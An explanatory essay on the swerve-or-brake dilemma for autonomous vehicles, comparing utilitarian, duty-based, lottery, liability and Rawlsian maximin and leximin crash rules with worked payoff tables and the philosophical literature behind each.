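# The Swerve-or-Brake Dilemma: Moral Rules as Decision Procedures for Autonomous Vehicles

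## The swerve-or-brake dilemma and how it is described formally

An autonomous vehicle is a car driven by software, which steers, accelerates and brakes using data from cameras and other sensors. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Autonomous vehicles still crash sometimes, because a moving car takes time to stop and people step into roads without warning. The swerve-or-brake dilemma arises when the car cannot stop in time and must either brake in its lane, endangering one person or group, or swerve and endanger another. Since about 2014, philosophers, economists and engineers have tried to state what the car should do in terms exact enough for a computer to follow.

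John Danaher describes the dilemma in a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017). A car with one passenger is driving down a city street when a group of pedestrians stumbles out from behind a parked car. If the car brakes and stays on course, it will not slow down enough and will almost certainly kill them all. If it swerves, it will hit a solid wall and almost certainly kill the passenger. Danaher expects real cars to face some variant of this dilemma, since human drivers already do and even the most cautious software cannot rule out a reckless pedestrian. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, summarises his argument that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice will rarely face the dilemma, while a car going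 fast enough to face it will rarely have the control to choose.

The first half of Danaher's case has happened. On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas in the company's model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The American road-safety regulator opened an investigation five days later. Its notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), does not mention swerving. The regulator is investigating whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given that it was within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard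 and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Most formal treatments of the dilemma start with the emergency and leave out how cautiously the car was driving before it.

### Where the case comes from

The swerve-or-brake dilemma descends from a thought experiment by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she imagined the driver of a runaway tram who cannot stop and can only choose between two tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill whoever is in its way. Foot wanted to know why people readily accept that the driver should steer towards the one man, yet are appalled at a judge who frames and executes an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, even though in both cases one person dies instead of five.

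She distinguished negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties to help them. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one person to help others, and the duty to help is generally weaker than the duty not to injure. Danaher's car looks more like the tram driver's case than the judge's, since the vehicle kills someone whichever way it goes. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, later named this family of puzzles the trolley problem.

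Jason Millar, a Canadian philosopher, described a version of the dilemma with an autonomous car in *An ethical dilemma*, published on Robohub in June 2014. In his tunnel problem, a car on a single-lane mountain road is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child runs across, trips, and blocks the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its occupant. One life is at stake either way, so counting lives doesn't settle the choice. This suited Millar, who was mainly asking who should decide. He compared the choice to an end-of-life decision in medicine, where doctors do not impose their own choice on a patient, and concluded that designers should often leave the decision to the person in the car.

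Two years later Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, added the truck case. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a car with five passengers. A head-on collision would kill all five. The car can escape on to the pavement, but an elderly pedestrian is walking there and would die. Notice that swerving has changed sides. In Danaher's and Millar's cases it sacrifices the passenger to spare people in the road, and in the truck case it saves the passengers by moving the danger on to a bystander. A rule such as "never swerve" therefore favours passengers in some cases and pedestrians in others. (Nyholm and Smids themselves used the case to argue that the likeness to the trolley problem is misleading, partly because designers choose in advance and under uncertainty.)

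Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, reduces these stories to a generic form. A well-maintained car is about to collide. It will brake in any case, and the question is whether it should also steer. It will hit something either way, but steering changes what it hits, and none of the things it could hit is another vehicle on the road. Danaher's and Millar's cases fit this definition, but the truck case does not. The dilemma also differs from the classic trolley problem, where one option is to do nothing, because here the car brakes as hard as it can under both options.

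### Inputs, rule, output

A decision procedure has three parts. The inputs are the possible actions, the people each action affects, and what each person would receive. The rule compares the actions, and the output is the action the car performs.

Writers on the dilemma usually arrange the inputs as a payoff table, a grid showing what each person receives under each possible action. The payoff is usually the person's chance of survival, between 0 and 1. A decision rule is any procedure that takes such a table and returns one action. "Do whatever is safest for the passenger" is a decision rule, even though it ignores everyone else's payoffs.

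Where the car does not know what will happen, the standard model, which Keeling sets out, adds some machinery. There is a list of possible worlds, exactly one of which is the real one. The software has a credence in each, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. Each action leads to some outcome in each world, and a utility function gives every outcome a number for how good or bad it is. The best-known decision rule tells the car to maximise expected utility:

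expected utility of an action = the sum, over all worlds, of (credence in that world × utility of the action's outcome there)

In an example with invented numbers, a car approaches a pedestrian who may step off the kerb. The software's credence that the pedestrian will step out is 0.02. Hitting the pedestrian at full speed has a utility of −100, hitting them after slowing down −5, slowing down unnecessarily −1, and driving on without incident 0. Keeping speed has an expected utility of 0.02 × −100 = −2, and slowing down has 0.02 × −5 + 0.98 × −1 = −1.08, so the car slows down. With these utilities, it does so whenever its credence is above roughly 1 in 96.

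Better sensors could improve the 0.02 but not the −100 or the −1, which depend on a judgment about how bad a collision is compared with a delay. Keeling argues that this judgment is still needed under uncertainty, because expected utility has no clear meaning until utility is defined. Utility can include more than harm, since Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough that the number can also reflect, say, whether the car killed a person or merely allowed them to die.

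### Where a rule could sit in a driving system

In the textbook account, the software detects what is around the car, predicts where moving objects will go, and then, as Nyholm and Smids describe it, calculates the likely consequences of different combinations of braking and swerving. The motion planner handles this last stage. It gives each possible path for the next few seconds a penalty score and picks the path with the lowest score. A moral rule would fit most naturally as part of that score.

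Current systems depart from the textbook design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that combines camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with lasers) to represent the objects around the car. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, runs alongside it for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths, which a separate onboard validation layer then checks. Tesla has moved further from the textbook design. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, it replaced its older modular code with a single network trained end to end, and its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave as one reason that "codifying human values was really difficult."

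This affects whether anyone could install a moral rule at all. Himmelreich worries, in an objection Keeling discusses, that trolley cases suit a "top-down" design, where the car follows explicit rules, while engineers mostly build "bottom-up", with neural networks that learn behaviour from data and contain no explicit rules. The contrast is probably too sharp for a system like Waymo's. Its networks learn, but they also produce an explicit list of objects, and engineers could in principle write a rule about those objects in the validation layer. They could also shape what the software learns during training, when it earns rewards and penalties in a simulator, by penalising some kinds of collision more heavily. Waymo mentions no rule for weighing one person against another in either place.

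### Games, dominant strategies and equilibria

So far, only the car has made a choice. A game is a situation in which two or more parties choose and each one's result depends on the others' choices. Suppose Anna and Ben drive up to opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and each can go or wait. If both go, they meet in the middle, one has to reverse, and each loses 60 seconds. If both wait, each loses 20 seconds. If only one goes, that driver loses nothing and the other loses 10 seconds. The table gives the seconds lost, Anna's before Ben's, so smaller numbers are better.

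| | Ben goes | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna goes** | 60, 60 | 0, 10 |
| **Anna waits** | 10, 0 | 20, 20 |

Anna's best choice depends on what Ben does. If he goes, she should wait, losing 10 seconds instead of 60. If he waits, she should go, losing no time instead of 20 seconds. She therefore has no dominant strategy, that is, no choice that is best for her whatever he does. If the bridge were widened to two lanes, going would be her dominant strategy, because she would lose no time by going and would always lose some by waiting.

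A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Two of the four cells for the narrow bridge are Nash equilibria. If Anna goes and Ben waits, Anna would lose time by waiting and Ben would lose much more by going, so neither has a reason to change. The same holds if Ben goes and Anna waits. The other two cells are not equilibria, because if both go, either driver would do better to wait, and if both wait, either would do better to go. The numbers don't determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach, but a priority sign would.

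An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In Philosophical Disquisitions' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner's dominant strategy is to inform on the other, but they get five years each if both inform and only two each if both stay silent.

### One decider, many buyers, or two road users

Even though the swerve-or-brake dilemma affects several people, it is a decision problem because only the car's software acts, under a rule that its designers chose. People who write about autonomous vehicle crashes use the word "game" loosely. Philosophical Disquisitions, for example, lists the passenger and four pedestrians as "players", although the pedestrians are already in the road and the passenger has no controls. None of the five acts, so there are no responses to anticipate and no equilibrium to find. Applying a decision rule to the payoff table is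 enough to solve the problem.

Suppose that buyers may choose their own car's ethics setting, meaning its crash rule. A buyer might pick a setting that protects the occupants whatever the harm to others, or one that keeps total deaths down. How safe that buyer is depends on what everyone else picked, because any of the other cars could hit them. The choice is therefore a game in the game-theoretic sense, with many players who choose their settings long before any crash.

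Game theory can also describe how a car and a pedestrian interact in the seconds before the dilemma arises. The pedestrian at the kerb decides whether to step out, partly by guessing whether the car will stop. The software determines whether to slow the car, partly by predicting what the pedestrian will do. This is close to the narrow bridge, since both have reason to go and reason to avoid a collision, but the car weighs well over a tonne and a collision could kill the pedestrian.

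The same rule can do well in one of the three problems and badly in another, so it matters to keep them apart. The rule "Swerve whenever there are more people in the road than in the car" may look like the best choice for a single decider facing Danaher's street, but buyers might refuse to install it, and pedestrians who knew about it might step out more freely.

### Where the rule comes from

Most proposals for the rule draw on one of three traditions in ethics. Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on well-being, counting each person equally. When only lives are at stake, that usually means choosing the action with the highest expected number of survivors, which is the sum of everyone's survival chances. In duty-based ethics, some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even if they would produce a better total. Foot's ranking of the duty not to injure above the duty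 to help is one version. In contract-based ethics, the right rules are those that people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls, its best-known modern proponent, imagined a bargain in which nobody knows which person they will turn out to be, and called this the original position.

A moral theory can be correct without being a procedure that a computer should follow. Keeling borrows a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a decision procedure, which is a method of deliberating, and a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an action right. A utilitarian might think, for example, that people do more good by cultivating gratitude and kindness than by constantly calculating utilities. Keeling wants philosophers to supply the criterion and then work with engineers on the design. He opposes algorithms that take in a trolley case and return an action, because a real car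 may be unable to determine with certainty how many people are involved, let alone their chances of survival. Danaher is more hopeful about one such algorithm, by the philosopher Derek Leben. He argues on Philosophical Disquisitions that a car's computer could quickly calculate reasonable estimates of survival chances and keep them up to date.

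## Which action each moral rule selects from the same table

Philosophical Disquisitions turns the street case into a payoff table by assigning each person a chance of survival. The one passenger and four pedestrians would each normally have a 0.99 chance. If the car brakes in its lane and hits the pedestrians, each pedestrian's chance falls to 0.05. If it swerves into the wall, the passenger's chance falls to 0.01. These numbers are illustrative, and whether a real car could estimate them is a separate problem.

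| | Passenger | Each of four pedestrians | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake, hit the pedestrians** | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| **Swerve, hit the wall** | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |

The last column is the sum of everyone's chances, which is 0.99 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.19 for braking and 0.01 + 4 × 0.99 = 3.97 for swerving.

### Rules that need nothing but the table

A rule that counts lives selects the action with more expected survivors, so the car swerves. A passenger-first rule compares only the passenger's probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, so the car brakes. Danaher calls this a "Randian" algorithm, after Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness. A rule of compulsory self-sacrifice always spares the pedestrians, so the car swerves. Danaher calls this rule "heroic", although the passenger has no say in the sacrifice.

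One argument for counting lives appeals to self-interest. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, note that this argument parallels the economist John Harsanyi's work on distributing resources. Suppose someone will be one of the five people on the street and thinks each position equally likely. Their chance of survival is 1.19 ÷ 5, or about 0.24, if the car brakes and 3.97 ÷ 5, or about 0.79, if it swerves, so even a completely selfish person would choose swerving.

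Hübner and White reject the argument because it would also justify the "survival lottery", philosopher John Harris's 1975 thought experiment. Whenever two or more patients need different organs and no donor is available, a computer picks a healthy citizen at random, and doctors kill that person and give the organs to the patients. Fewer people die, and everyone is more likely to receive an organ than to lose one, yet hardly anybody accepts the scheme. A defender of counting lives could answer that the lottery kills people who were in no danger, while a car crash threatens everyone on the scene. But this answer depends on who was already in danger, and the survival table doesn't contain that information.

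### A ban on redirecting harm

Hübner and White propose that a car should minimise harm only among the people who are involved. It should not hit a pedestrian on the pavement or drive into a roadside café, even if that would reduce total deaths, because the people there are "uninvolved". But Hübner and White offer two definitions of "uninvolved" without choosing between them, and on Danaher's street the two lead to opposite actions.

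One definition, based on rights, counts a person as uninvolved if they would be unharmed were the car to take no action. Foot's ranking then puts that person's right not to be injured first. Danaher's passenger will be unharmed if the car stays in its lane, so the passenger is uninvolved and the car is not allowed to swerve.

The other definition relies on claims, meaning what people can fairly demand given their expectations and choices. In the Thomson example it comes from, five railway workmen on one track know the danger and earn extra pay for it, while one picnicker is on the other track because the mayor invited him and guaranteed that it was safe. If the mayor has to decide where a runaway trolley goes, Thomson thinks the picnicker has the stronger claim and the five should die. By this test, Danaher's passenger is involved because he chose to travel by car and benefits from self-driving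 technology, and the pedestrians are involved because they are in the road. Since nobody is uninvolved, the car minimises harm and swerves. In the truck case, both definitions protect the elderly pedestrian on the pavement.

The rights definition also requires a default course that counts as "no action". On Danaher's street, the default is presumably to stay in the lane, with the pedestrians ahead. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, simulated a car with a rigid barrier straight ahead and pedestrians off to one side. They coded a rule, which they call deontological (duty-based), that always keeps the car on its original path. This rule sacrifices the occupants on their road but would kill the pedestrians on Danaher's. It is also much cruder than a ban on redirecting harm, since the simulated car hits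 the barrier even when the other path is empty. Pickering and Burnham compare it with a "utilitarian" rule that picks whichever path has the lower injury cost. Over fifteen cases with two occupants, the costs add up to 2,150 for staying on course and 1,531 for the utilitarian rule. The utilitarian total could not have been higher, because that rule selects the lower cost every time. About 430 of the 619 points of difference come from the three cases in which the other path was empty, where no serious defender of duty-based ethics would want the car to hit the barrier.

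Foot might not have applied a ban here, because the car resembles her tram driver, who injures someone either way. Hübner and White reply that the person who matters is the programmer, who is more like a bystander with a switch than a driver. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, published on Justice Everywhere, the philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters for self-driving cars, but may apply to them differently because they are so unlike human agents.

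Redirecting a threat is also a special case within duty-based ethics. Kamm (2024) asks whether it might be permissible to redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town, even if one may not kill people in some other way to save the city. Anyone who answers yes has no general objection to swerving, but would object to using a person as a means of stopping the threat. The usual example is pushing a large man in front of a train to stop it. The philosopher Patrick Lin explains on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that the plan only works if the train hits the man, so whoever pushes him intends his death, which seems worse than merely foreseeing it.

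Danaher's passenger is in danger, but the plan does not use them to save the pedestrians. The wall stops the car, and the pedestrians would be just as safe if the passenger survived or if the seat were empty. A car with failed brakes might instead steer at a cyclist because the impact will slow it before it reaches a crowd. The survival chances could be identical to those in Danaher's table, but this plan depends on hitting someone. A programmer who wanted the car to respect this difference would have to give it a causal description of each manoeuvre as well as the survival chances.

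### Leaving the choice to a lottery

Counting lives always protects the larger side, whereas a lottery gives the person on the smaller side a chance of being protected. The simplest lottery is a coin toss between braking and swerving. Another weights the odds by the number of people on each side, which amounts to drawing one of the five at random and protecting that person's side. On Danaher's street, the car would then swerve with probability 4/5. The passenger's chance of survival before the draw would be 1/5 × 0.99 + 4/5 × 0.01, or about 0.21.

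| | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always swerve** | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |
| **Weighted lottery** | 0.21 | 0.80 | 3.41 |
| **Coin toss** | 0.50 | 0.52 | 2.58 |

In *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2020), Rutgers business ethicist Scharding defends a rule of this kind. The paper compares four options: killing fewer people, protecting passengers, showing equal concern for survival, and recognising everyone's interests. Scharding argues that writers on the trolley problem have assumed without proof that it is ethical to kill one person to spare five. The "new trolley problem" is to explain why it would be wrong to do so on the basis of numbers alone. Scharding answers that deciding this way disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group, because their interests make no difference to what happens.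 Scharding proposes dividing the risk proportionally among everyone exposed to it. Cars would then "probably (but not automatically)" kill fewer people.

The weighted lottery is a natural way to put Scharding's proposal into numbers. It yields about 0.56 fewer expected survivors per crash than always swerving, and one time in five the car hits four people to spare one. Utilitarians will deny that they ignore the passenger, since they give the passenger's chance of survival the same weight as anyone else's. Scharding's point must be that being counted isn't enough if it can never change what happens to the one person. More crash data wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about what respect requires. Scharding also hopes to win over people who approve of cars that kill fewer people but wouldn't buy one that might kill them. Raising the passenger's chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.21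 seems unlikely to persuade many of them.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that impartiality only requires a programmer to disregard the victims' personal characteristics. It doesn't select an action. Tossing a coin, staying on course, taking turns between the two options and saving the greater number are all compatible with it, so people are mistaken when they defend lotteries as the only impartial option. The researchers asked 102 people what a car with faulty brakes should do when it must kill one of two people: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, a man or a woman. Each question also offered one impartial alternative. Participants chose that alternative 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was a random choice and 61% when it was taking turns. No question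 offered both inaction and a lottery, so the comparison is indirect. Every case had one life on each side, so the results don't show how people would weigh four against one. Participants' preference for impartiality also depended on the victims. They chose the impartial alternative about 90% of the time between a man and a woman, but only 41% of the time between a child and an elderly person.

Paulo and colleagues also show why a lottery may need a second rule. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it goes left, and only the mother if it goes right. A draw among all three options leaves one chance in three that both die needlessly. The car should first rule out staying on course, then draw between left and right.

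### Who introduced the danger

None of these rules takes into account why the pedestrians are in the road. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Antti Kauppinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, argues that this can matter more than how many pedestrians there are. He accepts a form of harm minimisation when everybody is equally innocent. This form ignores harms that are too slight by comparison, so a driver should let a rock slide crush a thousand parked cars rather than permanently damage one cyclist's arm. Kauppinen uses two cases to argue for going beyond harm minimisation.

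In the first case, Tom, Dick and Harry are racing each other home from a party, high and ignoring traffic, when they jump over a wall in front of Ricky's truck. It is too late to brake, and Ricky can avoid them only by steering on to the footpath, where Sven is walking back from lunch. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer at Sven, even though that would put one life at risk instead of three. In the second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners the wrong way. They have every reason to believe the road is closed, and they jump over a barrier in front of Billy's car. Kauppinen thinks Billy should steer towards Ned, a pedestrian to the side, even though the survival chances could be the same as in the first case.

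For Kauppinen, the difference is liability. A person is liable to a harm if they have lost the right not to suffer it because of something they did. This is weaker than deserving the harm, and he describes Tom, Dick and Harry as just kids having fun. In an unavoidable accident, a person is liable if they are at least minimally responsible for the situation. This means they acted voluntarily, could have done something else without an unreasonable burden, and were in a position to know that their conduct carried a non-negligible risk of forcing such a choice. The marathon runners aren't liable because they weren't in a position to know this. Tom, Dick and Harry wouldn't be liable if they had been fleeing a terrorist attack, because they would have had no reasonable alternative. Where one party is liable and another isn't, whoever controls the vehicle should presumptively shift the risk towards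 the liable one.

Kauppinen then applies the principle to the car's user. Jerry keeps his self-driving car well maintained, but freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or drop into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry knew, or should have known, that using a car might one day endanger somebody, and he used it anyway. Janey took no comparable risk. A human driver in Jerry's position might be morally permitted not to sacrifice herself, but a programmer is a third party with no special tie to either of them and so should direct more of the risk at Jerry.

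Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that such a user did nothing different from any other user and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this clears Jerry of blame but not of liability, because Jerry's choice still created the risk. The reply will persuade only people who think it fair to distribute harm according to people's choices even when nobody did anything wrong. Since Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests a lottery, with perhaps a 4/5 chance that the car risks Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance that it risks Janey's. He also holds that a driver taking a heart attack patient to hospital is fully excused, and so not liable, if there is no other way to get there in time.

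On Danaher's street, the principle requires the car to hit the wall if the pedestrians are there through no fault of their own. If they were racing home drunk, both sides are liable, the pedestrians more so, and they should presumably bear more of the risk. To apply this principle, the car's software would need to determine what people knew and intended. Kauppinen, writing in about 2018, thought that "quite impossible" for cars of the near future. It is less clearly impossible today, because onboard models can interpret unusual scenes, and race numbers and a fallen sign are visible evidence. But the software would have to decide in the moments before impact. Kauppinen's default against the user avoids the problem, because the software can always identify who is inside the car.

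### Changing one entry at a time

The table below shows what the car hits under each rule when one feature of Danaher's case changes. The figures in brackets are the expected numbers of survivors if the car hits the pedestrians and if it hits the wall, in that order. The ban is the rights-based version, and the last column shows the chance of hitting the wall in the weighted lottery.

| Change | Counting lives | Passenger-first | Self-sacrifice | Ban on redirecting | Lottery |
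|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wall (1.19, 3.97) | Pedestrians | Wall | Pedestrians | 4/5 |
| One pedestrian | Pedestrian (1.04, 1.00) | Pedestrian | Wall | Pedestrian | 1/2 |
| Four passengers | Pedestrians (4.16, 4.00) | Pedestrians | Wall | Pedestrians | 1/2 |
| Pedestrians' chance when hit is 0.75 | Pedestrians (3.99, 3.97) | Pedestrians | Wall | Pedestrians | 4/5 |
| Passenger's chance at the wall is 0.98 | Wall (1.19, 4.94) | Pedestrians | Wall | Pedestrians | 4/5 |
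| Wall is straight ahead | Wall (1.19, 3.97) | Pedestrians | Wall | Wall | 4/5 |

Counting lives is the only rule here that responds to both the number of people and their chances of survival, and a very small difference can decide its verdict. With one pedestrian, it favours hitting the pedestrian by 0.04 expected survivors, only because Danaher assumed that the wall is slightly deadlier. Swapping his survival chances of 0.05 and 0.01 doesn't change its verdict on the original case but reverses maximin's. On the original table, maximin selects braking because the worst-off person then has a 0.05 chance of survival instead of 0.01.

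Passenger-first and self-sacrifice always select the same action, which counts against both. When the passenger has a 0.98 chance of surviving the wall, a passenger-first car still drives into four people to raise its passenger's chance of survival by one percentage point. When each pedestrian has a 0.75 chance of surviving the impact, compulsory self-sacrifice still requires a swerve that will almost certainly kill the passenger. A strict ban on redirecting harm has a similar flaw because it forbids the swerve that would lower the passenger's chance of survival by one percentage point and save almost four lives. Its defenders must therefore specify how much added risk counts as harm.

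Two rules can therefore select the same action for unrelated reasons. At 20 metres per second, with two occupants and two pedestrians, both of Pickering and Burnham's rules send the car into the barrier. The utilitarian rule selects the barrier because its cost is 390.2, against 476.4 for hitting both pedestrians, while the deontological rule selects it because it is straight ahead. With only one pedestrian, the cost of hitting that person is 238.2, so the utilitarian car steers into them and the deontological car still hits the barrier. Similarly, if Kauppinen's odds for Jerry and Janey were applied to Danaher's street, they would match the weighted lottery's odds of 4/5. With only one pedestrian, the weighted lottery drops to even odds, but Kauppinen's odds stay the same because they depend on who took the risk, not on how many people are on each side.

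Agreement about a particular crash is thus weak evidence for any one rule. *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* (Königs, 2022) goes further and recommends discounting intuitions about individual cases in favour of more general moral judgments. Someone choosing between counting lives and Kauppinen's principle would then ask whether people who create a danger should bear more of it, rather than how they feel about Danaher's passenger.

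## Protecting the person with the worst chance: the Rawlsian algorithm

On Danaher's street, a car that follows maximin brakes and hits four people to spare one. Derek Leben defends the rule all the same. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, offers it as an alternative to the utilitarian solution, and his argument has three premises:

- A crash rule is legitimate if self-interested people would agree to it in Rawls's original position.
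- Self-interested people in the original position would use maximin.
- In a crash, the payoff that matters is each person's chance of survival.

Rawls described people in the original position as choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, knowing only general facts about human life. Rahwan notes in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) that in a car crash, the veil would hide whether someone is a passenger or a pedestrian. Even a complete egoist would then have to consider how a rule treats everyone.

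The veil also hides people's tastes and plans, which is why survival becomes the payoff. Rawls distinguished primary goods, which people need whatever their aims, from goods that only some people want. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, lists life, health, opportunity and essential resources as primary goods. Someone who doesn't know whether they like coffee or television still knows they want to stay alive. Leben assumes that health is the main primary good at stake in a crash and uses the chance of survival to measure it. He would let the car consider a person's age and size, which affect the chance of survival, but not their religion or occupation.

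### From the payoff table to an action

Danaher's summary on Philosophical Disquisitions presents the algorithm as a loop:

1. Find the lowest chance of survival under each action.
2. Pick the action whose lowest chance is highest.
3. If actions tie, mask the tied values (remove them from the table) and go back to step 1.
4. If no values are left, choose at random between the tied actions.

On the standard table, the lowest survival chance is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so the car brakes at step 2 and the masking step is not needed. Braking leaves 2.78 fewer expected survivors than swerving (1.19 instead of 3.97). The car would still brake if there were 400 pedestrians in the road, each with a 0.05 chance of surviving, because the size of the group doesn't affect the choice.

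Rawls's own writings include neither the masking nor the random choice. Leben added them so that the procedure would always return a single action.

### When the worst chances are equal

Now suppose the pedestrians' chance of surviving the impact is also 0.01.

| | Passenger | Each of four pedestrians | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake** | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| **Swerve** | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |

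The lowest chance of survival is 0.01 under either action, so the car has to mask. If it removes every 0.01, braking has one 0.99 left and swerving has four. The lowest values are tied again, so the car removes them too and tosses a coin. If it instead removes only one 0.01 from each action, three people still have a 0.01 chance under braking, while everyone left under swerving has 0.99. The car therefore swerves and saves the four pedestrians. This person-by-person comparison is standard leximin.

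Leben has supported both versions. In his book, he says that the procedure in his earlier paper, which he now calls Maximin+, covered all the tied values. He still believes Rawls would have preferred it, but he has switched to leximin. Keeling had already noted in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that leximin, given complete information, saves the greater number in such cases, so the coin toss is not part of leximin.

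Leben changed his mind because of cases like the choice between payoffs of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2). The first is at least as good for everyone and better for one person, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Maximin+ removes all the 1s, then all the 2s, and tosses a coin. Leximin removes one 1 from each list, finds that the next-lowest values are 2 and 1, and picks the better list. Leben proves that leximin always picks the Pareto improvement. If both lists run from lowest to highest, the improved list never has a lower value than the other at the same position, and it has a higher value at the first position where they differ. He says he missed the problem because he had mostly been thinking about two people at a time.

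Leximin makes the rule more humane only in exact ties, which will be rare when the chances are estimates. If the pedestrians' chance of survival is 0.011 and the passenger's is 0.010, leximin has no tie to break, and the car hits all four pedestrians.

### Would people behind the veil choose maximin?

John Harsanyi accepted that people should choose moral rules without knowing who they will be, but he thought maximin was a terrible way to choose. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but taking it means catching a plane, which has a very small chance of crashing. Maximin considers only the worst possible outcome of each option, so the New Yorker has to take the tedious job, however small the chance of a crash and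 however good the job in Chicago.

Harsanyi would instead have the choosers assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected payoff. On Danaher's street, that means swerving, which raises the average survival chance from 0.238 to 0.794. Gustafsson (2018) writes in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that much of the debate about Rawls concerns whether he can plausibly keep such probabilities from the choosers.

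Leben concedes that a self-interested person in the original position should maximise expected value. In his example, the choice is between giving six people 10 units each and giving one of them 120 units and the rest nothing. The expected values are 10 and 20, so Harsanyi's chooser takes the gamble. Leben avoids this result by making the veil "thick", so that people see the payoffs but not how many people receive each one. They would know that hitting the pedestrians leaves somebody with a 0.05 chance of survival and hitting the wall leaves somebody with 0.01, but not that there are four pedestrians and one passenger. Since they can't calculate an average, he argues, they should choose the option with the best worst-case outcome.

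Leben argues that the veil should hide the headcount so that everyone's interests are identical. Someone who knew that only one person in fifty was paralysed could treat paralysis as a 2 percent risk and ignore it. But the interests of Harsanyi's choosers are already identical, because each of them has the same one-in-five chance of being the passenger. Hiding the headcount therefore makes the choice no more impartial and only removes the information that would favour the larger group.

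Ignorance of the headcount does not lead to maximin by itself either. Suppose the wall is flimsy, and swerving would bring it down on everyone, leaving all five with a 0.06 chance of survival. Braking still gives the passenger a 0.99 chance and each pedestrian 0.05. Maximin selects the swerve because 0.06 is higher than 0.05. A person behind the thick veil has no idea how likely they are to be the passenger, but braking gives them a better chance of survival unless their chance of being the passenger is below about 1 in 94, so choosing the swerve means treating a complete lack of information as near certainty of being a pedestrian.

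Leximin also fits badly with the thick veil. To see that four people at 0.01 is worse than one person at 0.01, the chooser has to know how many people are in that position. Leben wants the number of people to count when the losses are equal, but he doesn't want many smaller losses to outweigh one larger loss. Many people would find that morally attractive, but it is incomplete as an account of what self-interested people would choose, because anyone who can count the people in a tie can also work out Harsanyi's average.

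Rawls didn't recommend maximin for every choice. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* quotes two of his conditions for using it. The chooser must care "very little, if anything" about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives must have outcomes "that one can hardly accept". These conditions are plausible for the basic institutions of a society, where the guaranteed minimum might be a decent life. In Danaher's street example, the guaranteed minimum is a 5% chance of survival. Anybody would care about the difference between a 5% and a 99% chance, and the option maximin picks also has an outcome that one can hardly accept. So even a convinced Rawlsian could reject the rule for cars.

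### Gambling with survival

Keeling questions Leben's use of survival probabilities as payoffs. Survival is a primary good, he says, but it isn't obvious that a *probability* of survival is one. The people in Leben's original position are choosing between gambles whose prize is a primary good.

A pedestrian with a 0.05 chance of survival will either live or die, and using the chance instead of the outcome affects the verdict. Suppose the software had complete information about who would live and die, and assigned 1 to survival and 0 to death. Braking would probably produce the list 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, and swerving 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The lowest values tie, but the next-lowest is 0 for braking and 1 for swerving, so leximin would swerve and save the four pedestrians. On Danaher's table, the car hits them only because their deaths are slightly less certain than the passenger's.

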